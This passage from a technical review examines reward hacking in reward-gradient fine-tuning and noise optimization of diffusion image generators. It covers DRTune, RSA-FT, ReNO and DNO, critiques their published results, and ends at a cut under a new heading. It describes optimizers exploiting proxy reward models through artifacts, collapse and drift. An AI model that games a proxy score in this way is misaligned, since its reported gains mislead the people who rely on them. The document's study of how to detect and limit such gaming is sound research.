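Prabhudesai and colleagues tested what different denoising steps contribute by switching off a tuned model's learned correction for ten steps at a time. The early steps mainly affected what the image contained, and the late steps its fine detail.

Training on the last step can change more than fine detail, because all steps share the same weights. Clark and colleagues trained a model with DRaFT-1, then used the tuned weights for only the last part of the chain and the original weights before that. The images changed substantially only when the tuned weights ran for at least the last 10 to 20 of the 50 steps. Using the tuned weights first and the original weights afterwards also improved the images. Training on the last step evidently also affects what the network does at earlier steps. But nothing in the training tests whether this effect improves the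 layout, and the last-step gradient is nearly perpendicular to the gradient through more than 30 steps.

The best test of layout is the reward for left-right symmetry that Wu and colleagues added to their comparison. It penalizes the difference between an image $I$ and its mirror image, $\|I-\mathrm{flip}(I)\|_1/\mathrm{std}(I)$, and includes CLIP score as a second term to preserve the prompt's content. In another test, they prompted for an object "and books" and trained the model to lower an object detector's score for books.

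| Method | HPS v2.1 (higher is better) | Asymmetry (lower is better) | Detector score for books (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, last 20 steps | 39.43 | 0.733 | 0.0021 |
| DRaFT-LV | 39.02 | 0.765 | 0.1024 |
| DRaFT-10 | 37.62 | 0.725 | 0.0050 |
| AlignProp | 34.04 | 0.784 | 0.9266 |
| DRTune | 40.63 | 0.055 | 0.0001 |

Only DRTune learned symmetry, which fits the idea that late steps have little effect on layout. But AlignProp often trains early steps and still did worst. It was slow, and its gradient was unstable. With DRTune's stop-gradient, AlignProp reached a similar reward in about half as many iterations. Training early steps therefore helps only if the gradient that reaches them is usable.

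The books column shows that truncated methods can change more than texture. A low detector score could in principle come from a pattern that fools the detector, but Clark and colleagues' images show the same kind of change. After they trained against a detector for people, a prompt for a farmers' market produced only vegetables. Training with a strawberry detector filled a fruit bowl with strawberries.

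The choice of reward seems to affect texture more than the depth of the gradient does. Clark and colleagues rewarded images that lose little under JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and got plain backgrounds and smooth objects. Reversing the sign of the reward produced dense high-frequency patterns, which replaced recognizable content when training went on too long. The researchers also trained the generator to make pictures of mice, dogs and bears that an ImageNet classifier would label as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like fur, because the classifier relies heavily on texture. A preference model that relied on texture as heavily would also reward it, whichever steps received the gradient.

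Shrinking images for the reward model may also produce fine patterns. If the resizing step samples pixels at fixed positions, those pixels receive most of the gradient on every update, which could build up a grid. Wu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion XL, which produces 1024-by-1024 images, on HPS v2.1. They shifted each image by a small random number of pixels before shrinking it, so the sampled positions varied. Similar random shifts suppress high-frequency patterns in feature visualization.

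### Collapse and how to limit it

When Clark and colleagues fine-tuned models on Aesthetic Score, every gradient method they tried improved the images at first and then collapsed to nearly identical high-scoring ones. Fine-tuning on HPSv2 made the images more colorful and less photorealistic, and models trained too long on HPSv2 or PickScore lost both variety and realism. A model trained on a mixture of rewards added detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

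Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the reward model during training, did not stop the images from losing variety, even with 95% of the units switched off. A bonus for differences between images in the same batch increased variety but made the pictures overly stylized.

The remedy that worked best was to shrink the learned correction after training. The tuned layer computes $W_0x+\alpha BAx$, where $\alpha=1$ gives the fully tuned model and $\alpha=0$ the original. Intermediate values blend smoothly between the two, and a developer can choose one without retraining. Clark and colleagues compared this with early stopping, which uses a checkpoint from partway through training, and with a KL penalty:

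$$\beta\,\|\epsilon_{\text{tuned}}-\epsilon_{\text{original}}\|_2^2$$

The experiments used HPSv2 as the training reward and PickScore as a cross-reward check. For a given HPSv2 score, scaling preserved PickScore better than the other two methods did. The comparison is weaker than it looks because both scores are built on CLIP. The KL penalty also covered only the last denoising step, so it did not constrain the earlier ones.

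Scaling shrinks the useful part of the change along with the artifacts, so it works only where the improvement remains noticeable and the damage is hard to see. Such a range often exists. Wu and colleagues combined early stopping with $\alpha=0.7$ for their tuned Stable Diffusion XL, and people preferred its images to the original model's 69% of the time. The margin was smallest for photographs, and the images were still less realistic than those from Midjourney, a commercial generator.

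*Annealed Importance Guidance*, a method from *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), blends the two models' predictions during sampling instead of their weights:

$$\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Here $f$ is each model's estimate of the direction toward more probable images. The weight $\gamma(t)$ starts high, so the base model sets the variety of layouts, and then falls, so the tuned model moves each image toward a nearby high-reward one. Clark and colleagues in effect tested an abrupt version of this switch when they used the tuned weights only at the end of the chain. The schedule should help keep images varied, but it does less to prevent grain, because the tuned model has the most influence when fine texture forms. Blending also requires running both models at any step where neither weight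 is zero.

These remedies all limit how far the model follows the reward gradient, whereas Kim and Sim's flattening method changes the gradient itself.

### Few-step models trained on rewards

The experiments above mostly used Stable Diffusion versions from 2022 and 2023, with dozens of denoising steps. Many newer generators need only about four steps because developers train them to reproduce the output of a slower model, a process called distillation. Some methods add a reward $r$ to this training and minimize $L_{\text{distill}}-r$. The distillation loss is supposed to keep the images natural while the reward improves them.

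Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, examined published samples from two such methods, RG-LCM and Diff-Instruct++, and found text and objects repeated in the backgrounds. They suspected reward hacking. To test whether the reward dominated training, they reimplemented Diff-Instruct++ with its best reported settings and measured the size of each loss's gradient. The reward gradient was much larger throughout. When they switched the reward to HPS v2.1, both methods collapsed.

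A larger gradient shows which loss drives the updates but doesn't show that the updates are harmful. The scores are better evidence of harm. All of these models start from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the last three take four steps.

| Model | HPS v2.1 | Aesthetic Score | CLIP score × 100 | ImageReward | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 25 steps | 30.19 | 5.87 | 34.28 | 0.81 | 29.11 |
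| RG-LCM | 31.44 | 6.12 | 29.14 | 0.67 | 52.01 |
| Diff-Instruct++ | 31.83 | 6.09 | 29.22 | 0.72 | 55.52 |
| R0 | 33.70 | 6.11 | 32.13 | 1.22 | 33.79 |

RG-LCM and Diff-Instruct++ scored higher on HPS and Aesthetic Score but lower on CLIP score and ImageReward, and their FID nearly doubled. Hyper-SD, which also takes four steps, had an FID of 30.32, so the low step count does not explain the increase. The figures for RG-LCM and Diff-Instruct++ come from reproductions by Luo and colleagues, and the methods' original developers might have got better results.

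R0, which Luo and colleagues later renamed Reward-Instruct, drops the distillation loss. It maximizes several rewards at once, after rescaling their gradients to equal size, and penalizes the squared distance between the tuned and original weights. The penalty limits the weight change during training, much as Clark and colleagues' scaling does afterwards. Without the penalty, the generator collapsed even with several rewards.

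Luo and colleagues argue that good images score well on every reward, while artifacts are specific to one reward. In their tests, training on a single reward gave oversaturated images, and training on a combination gave better ones. But rewards built on CLIP may well share artifacts. R0's gains on HPS, ImageReward and CLIP score are weak evidence, because it trains on those kinds of reward. Its FID is more informative. It was far better than that of the two earlier methods but slightly worse than the base model's.

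The reported faults are repeated objects and oversaturation, neither of which is mainly high-frequency. Luo and colleagues even lost fine detail when they optimized against reward models at 1024 by 1024, because most reward models were trained on small images. They had to add a separate term to make the images sharp.

### The HPSv3 gradient on FLUX.1-dev

High-frequency artifacts do appear in a more recent experiment. In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model, on the gradient of HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, and they report oversaturation and high-frequency artifacts in an appendix of sample images. This was a baseline for their own method, adversarial imitation learning, which trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the generator's images from 13,000 images made by a stronger Google model. Unlike a frozen reward model, the discriminator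 keeps learning while the generator follows its gradient, so a pattern that makes it misclassify images soon stops working.

UniGenBench and DPG-Bench test how well images follow prompts, and UnifiedReward is another learned score.

| Training of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | UniGenBench | DPG-Bench | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.71 | 51.84 | 76.74 | 3.297 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the 13,000 images | 9.28 | 58.22 | 80.34 | 3.306 |
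| HPSv3 gradient | 12.21 | 58.50 | 82.15 | 3.425 |
| Imitation learning | 10.82 | 62.17 | 84.14 | 3.394 |
| HPSv3 gradient and imitation learning | 12.94 | 60.88 | 84.49 | 3.483 |

After training on HPSv3, both prompt-following scores are well above those of the untuned model and at least as high as after ordinary fine-tuning. They are lower only in comparison with imitation learning, but Ma and colleagues call the result reward hacking because the scores "degrade significantly". Since the trained reward rose by a large amount and the other scores rose by less, the evidence for hacking is the visible artifacts.

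The experiment is also informative about truncation. To save computation, Ma and colleagues take a finished image $x_0$, mix in noise $\epsilon$ at a random level $t$ between 0 and 1, let the model take one denoising step of size $\delta$, and then subtract the remaining known noise. Their formula simplifies to

$$x_0'=x_0-\frac{\delta}{1-t+\delta}\big(v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x_0)\big)$$

where $v_\theta$ is the direction the model predicts and $\epsilon-x_0$ the true one. The fraction also multiplies the reward gradient on its way to the model. It is about $\delta$ when there is little noise and rises to 1 for pure noise, so the early, noisy steps receive the strongest push. Ma and colleagues built the HPSv3 baseline by putting the frozen reward model in the discriminator's place, so it presumably used the same update. If so, the high-frequency artifacts arose without any restriction to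 late steps, which counts against truncation as their main cause.

The oversaturation need not come from the gradient at all, since Hong and colleagues saw it without using one.

A second baseline in the same study declined more clearly. Ma and colleagues trained their own reward model to prefer the 13,000 images to FLUX's output, then used its gradient to fine-tune the generator. After 50 updates, the generator beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four measures. After 400, the reward had risen further, but HPSv3, which was not used in this training, had dropped from 10.18 to 8.90, and UniGenBench from 59.76 to 57.97. Early stopping based on a score not used in training would have prevented this decline.

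Adding imitation learning to the HPSv3 gradient raised all four scores, and Ma and colleagues conclude that imitation learning prevents reward hacking. Some of the improvement may come from the 13,000 images, which contain information about good pictures that HPSv3 lacks. The HPSv3 gradient still lowered the UniGenBench score, from 62.17 with imitation learning alone to 60.88 with both.

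## Flattening the reward during fine-tuning

Kim and Sim's Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT) also follows the gradient of a frozen reward model. Before each update, it changes the generated image slightly in the direction that lowers its score fastest, then uses the gradient at the changed image. It can be added to ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp or DRTune and needs no extra data or second network.

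The method assumes that reward hacking is an adversarial attack by the generator on the reward model. If so, false gains should occur where a tiny change in the image causes a large change in the score, and training should go better if the gradient avoids such places.

### Reward sharpness

Kim and Sim define the sharpness of a reward as the drop in score under the worst change $\delta$ of size at most $\rho$, averaged over images:

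$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}r(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Finding the exact minimum would take a search for every image. But over a short enough distance the score is nearly linear, $r(x+\delta)\approx r(x)+g^\top\delta$ with $g=\nabla_x r(x)$, and a linear function falls fastest straight against its gradient. One step of length $\rho$ in that direction gives

$$S\approx\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-r\Big(x-\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big)\Big]\approx\rho\,\mathbb{E}_x\|g\|$$

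For small $\rho$, then, sharpness is little more than the length of the gradient, so it measures how steep the reward is rather than how abruptly the slope changes. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about a similar measure for a network's weights.

RSA-FT trains on the flattened reward, $\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}r(x+\delta)$. Flattening removes narrow peaks but leaves long slopes alone. In one dimension, a bump narrower than $2\rho$ disappears, because every point on it is within $\rho$ of its edge. If the score instead rises steadily as colors get more vivid, the flattened score is lower everywhere by the same amount and rises just as fast. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, the gradient at the shifted point is

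$$\nabla r\Big(x-\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big)\approx g-\rho H\frac{g}{\|g\|}=\nabla\big(r-\rho\|g\|\big)$$

Training therefore maximizes roughly the score minus a penalty on the reward's steepness, and the penalty affects the gradient only where the steepness varies. RSA-FT could suppress isolated patterns that happen to score well, but it could do little about a reward model that favors saturated colors in every image.

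### Perturbing the image and the weights

Kim and Sim apply the same idea to the generator's weights, with a second perturbation:

$$\epsilon=-\rho_w\,\frac{\nabla_\theta r}{\|\nabla_\theta r\|}$$

The image perturbation $\delta$ can be any pattern of pixels, but a small change to the weights can change the image only in ways the generator easily produces. The two perturbations therefore test the score on different sets of nearby images.

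Each update goes as follows:

1. draw a prompt and some noise, and generate an image
2. compute the gradient of the score with respect to the image, which gives $\delta$
3. compute the gradient with respect to the weights, which gives $\epsilon$
4. score the image that the weights $\theta+\epsilon$ produce, with $\delta$ added to it
5. apply the gradient of that score to the original weights $\theta$, treating $\epsilon$ as a constant

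The weight perturbation comes from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, developed for ordinary training. SAM looks for weights $w$ whose whole neighborhood has a low loss $L$:

$$\min_w\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon)$$

Foret and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with one gradient step, and RSA-FT does the same with the sign reversed. In one test, SAM cut a classifier's error on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. Each SAM update needs two rounds of backpropagation, so they let the runs without SAM train for up to twice as many epochs. Kim and Sim kept each method's original number of iterations, so the RSA-FT runs used more computation.

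Kim and Sim justify combining the two perturbations by citing *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024). A layer that computes $Wx$ produces $Wx+W\delta$ when its input changes by $\delta$ and $Wx+\Delta x$ when its weights change by $\Delta$, so a network that tolerates one kind of change should partly tolerate the other. In that paper's experiments, an ordinary classifier got 3.4% of attacked images right, one trained with SAM got 25.4%, and an adversarially trained one got 57.5%. SAM also raised accuracy on unattacked images from 76.0% to 78.7%, while adversarial training lowered it to 64.2%.

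In that work, though, the perturbed weights belong to the classifier under attack. The argument carries over only loosely to RSA-FT, which perturbs the generator and leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. A closer parallel is the language-model paper *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). It proves, under assumptions that include normally distributed outputs, that a reward maximum that is flat in a model's weights is also robust to small changes in the model's outputs.

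The other inspiration is randomized smoothing, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). This method runs a trained classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class. With two classes and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, if the top class has probability $p$, no change to the image smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, that distance is about 1.16. RSA-FT also aims to make a fixed network behave more smoothly, but it uses the worst nearby image instead of an average and has no such guarantee. Cohen and colleagues also show that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged, a limit that RSA-FT shares.

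Kim and Sim set both $\rho$ and $\rho_w$ to 0.01. Spread over the 786,432 values of a 512-by-512 image, a distance of 0.01 averages about 0.00001 per value. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is roughly 1/350 of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Unless the code measures $\rho$ in other units, the reward's gradient would have to vary over extremely short distances for such a small shift to change training noticeably.

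### Whether sharpness tracks quality

To test their hypothesis, Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and measured sharpness throughout training. They used PickScore and ImageReward as substitutes for human preference. Both scores tended to be lower when sharpness was higher, with correlations of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward.

The correlations fit the hypothesis, but they come from a single training setup and from measurements taken throughout training. Anything that grows steadily over that period, as distance from the base model probably does, will correlate with a falling score, so the test does not separate the adversarial explanation from drift. Comparing images from the same stage of training, to see whether the sharper ones are also worse, would have been more informative. PickScore, which gave the stronger correlation, and HPSv2 are both built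 on CLIP.

Kim and Sim mention in a footnote that they tried multi-step perturbations but found that the one-step version correlated best with generalization. This is odd because more steps should come closer to the true minimum in the definition. Choosing the measure for its correlation also makes that correlation look stronger than it would in a fresh test.

Research on classifiers gives another reason for caution. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the sharpness of the loss with respect to the weights in networks trained on ImageNet and in fine-tuned versions of CLIP and a language model. Sharpness correlated mostly with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data unlike their training data. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) still describes the evidence as conflicting and proposes a new definition of sharpness. None of this work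 concerns how a reward responds to changes in an image, so it does not refute Kim and Sim.

### Scores with and without flattening

Training on the flattened reward is a better test than the correlation because it changes sharpness directly. The table shows scores on prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark. Each arrow goes from the original method's score to its score with RSA-FT.

| Generator | Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
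|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Untuned | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| | DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| | AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| | ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| | DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Untuned | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
| | ReFL | 31.21 → 32.66 | 22.66 → 23.08 | 1.039 → 1.111 |
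| | DRTune | 32.36 → 33.74 | 22.78 → 22.94 | 1.095 → 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Untuned | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| | ReFL | 31.22 → 31.43 | 22.37 → 22.41 | 1.151 → 1.168 |
| | DRTune | 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.162 → 1.212 |

Several published numbers contradict each other. For DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the main results table gives an ImageReward of 1.452 after RSA-FT, a gain of 0.61, but the text and the ablation both give 0.903, a gain of 0.061. The main table lists 0.903 for ReFL, one row above DRTune, while the ablation lists 0.932 for ReFL, so a value is probably in the wrong row. The table above uses the ablation's figures for both methods.

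The printed gains for Stable Diffusion 3 are also wrong. Those for HPSv2.1 and ImageReward repeat the gains for Stable Diffusion XL, so ReFL's improvement on HPSv2.1 appears as 1.45 when the scores differ by 0.21. The tables label one method DRaFT-LV, while the description of the experiments lists it as DRaFT-K with $K=1$. The errors in the gains exaggerate some improvements but do not change their direction. RSA-FT raised every score in the table. It did the same on a second set of prompts, DrawBench, and on FLUX.1-dev, where HPSv2.1 rose by 0.16 with ReFL and 0.26 with DRTune.

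It is less clear that these gains come from less reward hacking. Kim and Sim say that DRaFT-LV and AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 while other scores fell. But of the scores in the results tables, which include ImageReward, only PickScore ever falls below its untuned value, and by at most 0.34. By this measure, there was little hacking to remove.

RSA-FT also raised HPSv2.1, the reward used in training or a close relative of it. If flattening only removed false gains, that score should rise less than before while the others rise more. All three rose together, which could mean that RSA-FT is a better optimizer. Comparing PickScore at equal values of HPSv2.1, as Clark and colleagues did for their remedies, would distinguish the two explanations.

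AlignProp shows the most striking improvement with RSA-FT, but without it, AlignProp barely raised HPSv2.1 above the untuned model's score. The DRTune paper also found AlignProp slow and unstable, though it still learned a good deal in that paper's comparison. Flattening may mostly have stabilized a training run that was going badly. With ReFL and DRTune, the gains on scores not used in training were small.

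Kim and Sim also trained on combinations of HPSv2, PickScore and Aesthetic Score. RSA-FT raised ImageReward, which was not used in training, by another 0.010 to 0.076. Flattening evidently still has some effect when several rewards already limit one another.

### Which perturbation matters

For the ablation, Kim and Sim used each perturbation alone on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The figures are HPSv2.1 scores.

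| Method | Neither | Image only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 27.30 | 27.83 | 28.28 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 30.98 | 31.56 | 32.02 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.67 | 35.77 | 35.81 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.09 | 34.81 | 35.57 |

They conclude that each perturbation improves every score and that the two reinforce each other. The first claim fails for DRTune, where perturbing only the weights lowered HPSv2.1 and either perturbation alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83. The second is clearly supported only for DRTune, where the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. With AlignProp and ReFL, either perturbation gave most of the benefit and the other added little.

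On Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune scored slightly higher with the weight perturbation alone (32.01 on HPSv2.1 and 22.48 on PickScore) than with both weight and image perturbations (31.86 and 22.41). Raising the image perturbation from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered HPSv2.1 to 31.20, just below the 31.31 of unmodified DRTune. Many of these differences are small enough to be noise, and Kim and Sim report no repeated runs. They also chose $\rho$ and $\rho_w$ using the same test prompts as in the main comparison.

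The ablation does not compare the worst-case shift with a random shift of the same size. If random shifts worked equally well, the benefit would come from adding noise to training, not from the worst-case direction. Kim and Sim also do not report how sharp the reward was after RSA-FT, so the method may not have flattened it. That doubt is reasonable because *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (2025) found that SAM had almost no effect on diffusion models at its usual strengths and needed much stronger settings. However, that study used the ordinary denoising loss, and a reward may respond differently.

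### Human judgments and distance from the base model

Seventeen annotators compared images from ReFL and DRTune with and without RSA-FT, on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. Kim and Sim report that, across the four combinations of method and generator, RSA-FT won 57.2% to 65.4% of the comparisons on visual quality and 56.9% to 67.9% on how well the image matched the prompt. These human judgments are better evidence than another learned score, but Kim and Sim do not say how many images each person judged, and they describe the study as too small for definitive conclusions. The study also left out DRaFT-LV and AlignProp, the two methods they had singled out for reward hacking.

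If reward hacking is mainly drift away from the base model's images, a successful remedy should reduce that drift. Kim and Sim measured the FID between images from the tuned and original generators. RSA-FT lowered it from 76.36 to 48.70 with ReFL but raised it from 88.82 to 92.92 with DRTune. The improvement with ReFL could therefore come from less drift, a better gradient or both, but less drift can't explain the improvement with DRTune. This somewhat supports the adversarial explanation, though the evidence is one pair of runs, and a higher FID can also mean that the images improved.

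### Whether the exploited directions are high-frequency

Neither the paper nor its appendix includes a frequency spectrum. Kim and Sim describe mostly structural errors in the unflattened models' images, such as distorted lettering and malformed bodies, and they judged the RSA-FT images to be sharper. If the main problem had been extra grain, one might have expected flattening to make the images smoother.

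The method has no built-in preference for any frequency either, because the image perturbation $\delta$ follows the reward gradient and is as fine or coarse as that gradient. Maiya and colleagues found that attacks on ImageNet classifiers can work through low and middle frequencies, and RSA-FT would oppose those perturbations in the same way. Its results are compatible with an adversarial account of reward hacking in which fine texture plays only a small part. Since the algorithm computes $\delta$ at every update, anyone who reruns it could compare the spectrum of $\delta$ with that of the images, which would show directly which frequencies HPSv2 is most sensitive to.

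## Optimizing the noise under a probability penalty

Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, so the generator can learn to draw new textures. Noise optimization keeps the weights fixed, but it can still produce unnatural images. The generator was trained to denoise ordinary random noise, and an optimizer can move the noise far from anything the generator was trained on.

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a penalty on improbable noise. The method, DNO, builds on two ideas from earlier work: sending the gradient through the whole denoising chain and keeping the noise at its normal length.

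### DOODL

Gradient guidance scores the estimate $\hat x_0$, which poorly predicts the finished image in the early steps. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, instead ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 through all 50 steps, scored the finished image and passed the gradient back to the starting noise $x_T$. They believed their method, DOODL, was the first to optimize a diffusion model's noise directly. To save memory, they used an invertible version of the sampler, which recomputes each earlier step from the later one instead of storing it.

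Wallace and colleagues expected changes to the noise to be more meaningful than adversarial changes to the pixels, because every change to the noise passes through the generator. As precautions, they also capped each entry of the gradient, added a little fresh noise, averaged the score over 16 random crops of the image, and rescaled the noise to its original length after each update to keep it on what they call the "gaussian shell".

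These precautions did not fully protect the images. When Wallace and colleagues optimized Aesthetic Score on 128 images, raters preferred DOODL's version to the original in 58% of cases and the original in 31%. Raters were almost evenly split between DOODL and ordinary gradient guidance, at 48% to 45%, and DOODL was more likely to deform the content. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the aesthetic model rewards vivid color and contrast, which a rough gradient can produce as well as an exact one.

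### ReNO

*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) made noise optimization much faster by using distilled generators that produce an image in one step. Each gradient passes through the generator only once, which also avoids the exploding gradients of long chains. ReNO takes 50 gradient steps in 20 to 50 seconds and returns the highest-scoring image it found. In the paper's comparison, DOODL needed 20 minutes per image.

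ReNO maximizes a weighted sum of four rewards: ImageReward (weight 1), HPSv2 (5), PickScore (0.05) and CLIP score (1). The weights mostly compensate for the different ranges of the scores, but they also give ImageReward some extra emphasis. The table shows how each reward affects the images from SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The color, shape and texture columns come from a model that answers questions about whether each object has the attributes named in the prompt.

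| Reward optimized | Color | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIP score | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

CLIP score and ImageReward improved prompt-following at the expense of Aesthetic Score, while the combination improved both. ImageReward alone accounts for most of the gain in prompt-following. This gain may be inflated, since ImageReward and the model that answers the questions are both built on BLIP. But GenEval, which uses an object detector, also rose from 0.49 to 0.62 with all four rewards, and people preferred the optimized images to SD-Turbo's own 77% of the time. Most of the improvement at 50 steps therefore looks real.

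Eyring and colleagues also tested leaving out one reward at a time. When they left out ImageReward, its score still rose from 0.552 to 1.243 on SD-Turbo and improved for 90% of images. This is the most informative of the four checks, because the other three scorers share a CLIP architecture. The images also became less alike across 50 seeds, with the similarity of their features in DINO, a separate vision network, falling from 0.770 before optimization to 0.712 after.

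They argue that a well-calibrated generator with frozen weights should not show reward hacking as long as the noise stays close to its original distribution. But they advise against searching for the true optimum, because it might be an adversarial image. They also report that optimizing Aesthetic Score alone raised the score without always improving the picture, and they suspect this reward is easier to hack because it ignores the prompt.

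### The map from noise to image in DNO

DNO uses ordinary models with many denoising steps. Its sampler, DDIM, can add fresh noise $\sigma_t z_t$ at each step, and the parameter $\eta$ controls how much. At $\eta=0$, every $\sigma_t$ is zero, so the starting noise $x_T$ alone determines the image. At $\eta=1$, the image also depends on the noise added during sampling. In both cases, the image is a deterministic function $M_\theta(z)$ of a vector $z$ containing all the noise used, and DNO changes $z$ by gradient ascent on the reward $r(M_\theta(z))$.

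DOODL and ReNO optimize only $x_T$. Tang and colleagues optimize the injected noise as well, which raises the reward faster in their tests. For a 512-by-512 image from Stable Diffusion 1.5, $x_T$ has $4\times64\times64=16{,}384$ values, and 50 steps of noise have about 819,000. They also show that the best reward within reach cannot be lower:

$$\max_{x_T,z_1,\dots,z_T} r\big(M_\theta(x_T,z_1,\dots,z_T)\big)\;\ge\;\max_{x_T} r\big(M_\theta(x_T,z^{\text{ODE}}_1,\dots,z^{\text{ODE}}_T)\big)$$

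Here $z^{\text{ODE}}_t$ is the injected noise that reproduces the $\eta=0$ sampler. The right-hand side restricts the search to those values, so its maximum cannot exceed the unrestricted maximum on the left.

The extra freedom also gives the optimizer more ways to hack the reward. Noise injected in the late steps enters while fine texture is forming, so optimizing it can change texture more directly than optimizing $x_T$ can. Tang and colleagues compared the two versions by how fast the reward rose, so their comparison doesn't show whether the faster one produces more artifacts.

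### What the improvement theorem guarantees

Tang and colleagues prove that every step of DNO improves the distribution of images. Write $F(z)=r(M_\theta(z))$ for the reward as a function of the noise, and assume that $F$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. A standard inequality then limits how far the reward can fall below a straight-line prediction:

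$$F(z')\ge F(z)+\nabla F(z)^\top(z'-z)-\tfrac L2\|z'-z\|^2$$

Substituting the gradient step $z'=z+\ell\nabla F(z)$, where $\ell$ is the step size, gives

$$F(z')\ge F(z)+\Big(\ell-\frac{\ell^2L}{2}\Big)\|\nabla F(z)\|^2$$

The term in brackets is positive for any step size between 0 and $2/L$. Averaging over random starting noises gives the theorem that the expected reward rises at every step until the gradient vanishes. The gradient can vanish because the image has reached a peak of the reward, because small changes in the noise no longer affect the image, or because the reward only increases in directions the generator cannot produce.

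"Improved" here means a higher average of the proxy reward $r$. The proof doesn't cover human judgments of the images or how far they move from the base model's, and it would hold equally well for a reward that increased with grain. It also applies to plain gradient ascent, whereas the experiments use Adam, which rescales each coordinate of the step.

A toy example shows how far an image can drift while its reward rises. Tang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model to generate points on a ring around the origin, with radii between 0.8 and 1.2, and rewarded points for being close to $(1.4, 1.4)$. That target lies outside the ring, about 1.98 from the origin. After 1,000 gradient steps, every generated point had left the ring, although the model's weights had not changed.

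They call this out-of-distribution reward hacking, and distinguish it from cases where an image exploits a shortcut in the reward model but still looks like the base model's ordinary output. Their remedy targets only the out-of-distribution kind, so it tests fairly directly whether reward hacking is drift but does little to test the adversarial explanation.

### Why the length of the noise is not enough

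In many dimensions, almost all of a standard normal distribution's mass lies far from zero, unlike in one dimension. If $z$ has $n$ independent standard normal values, each squared value averages 1 with variance 2, so the squared length $\|z\|^2$ averages $n$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2n}$. For $n=16{,}384$, that is $16{,}384\pm181$, so the length is almost always close to 128, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

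The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but random sampling essentially never lands near it because the region around it has almost no volume. When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion an all-zero vector with the prompt "black duck", the image contained nothing recognizable.

DOODL's rescaling keeps the length fixed. ReNO adds the log-probability of the length to its objective:

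$$K(z)=(n-1)\log\|z\|-\tfrac12\|z\|^2$$

This is largest at $\|z\|=\sqrt{n-1}$, again about 128. But neither rescaling nor $K$ would rule out a vector of 16,384 ones, which has length exactly 128 and is not noise.

More importantly for reward hacking, an optimizer can reach an extremely unlikely reward with a noise vector of ordinary length. Suppose the reward were linear in the noise, $F(z)=g^\top z$. Its standard deviation across random draws would be $\|g\|$. Moving $z$ a distance of 10 along $g$ would raise the reward by $10\|g\|$, or ten standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in $10^{23}$ draws. The typical length would grow only from 128 to $\sqrt{16{,}384+100}\approx128.4$, which is well within the normal range.

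### The probability penalty

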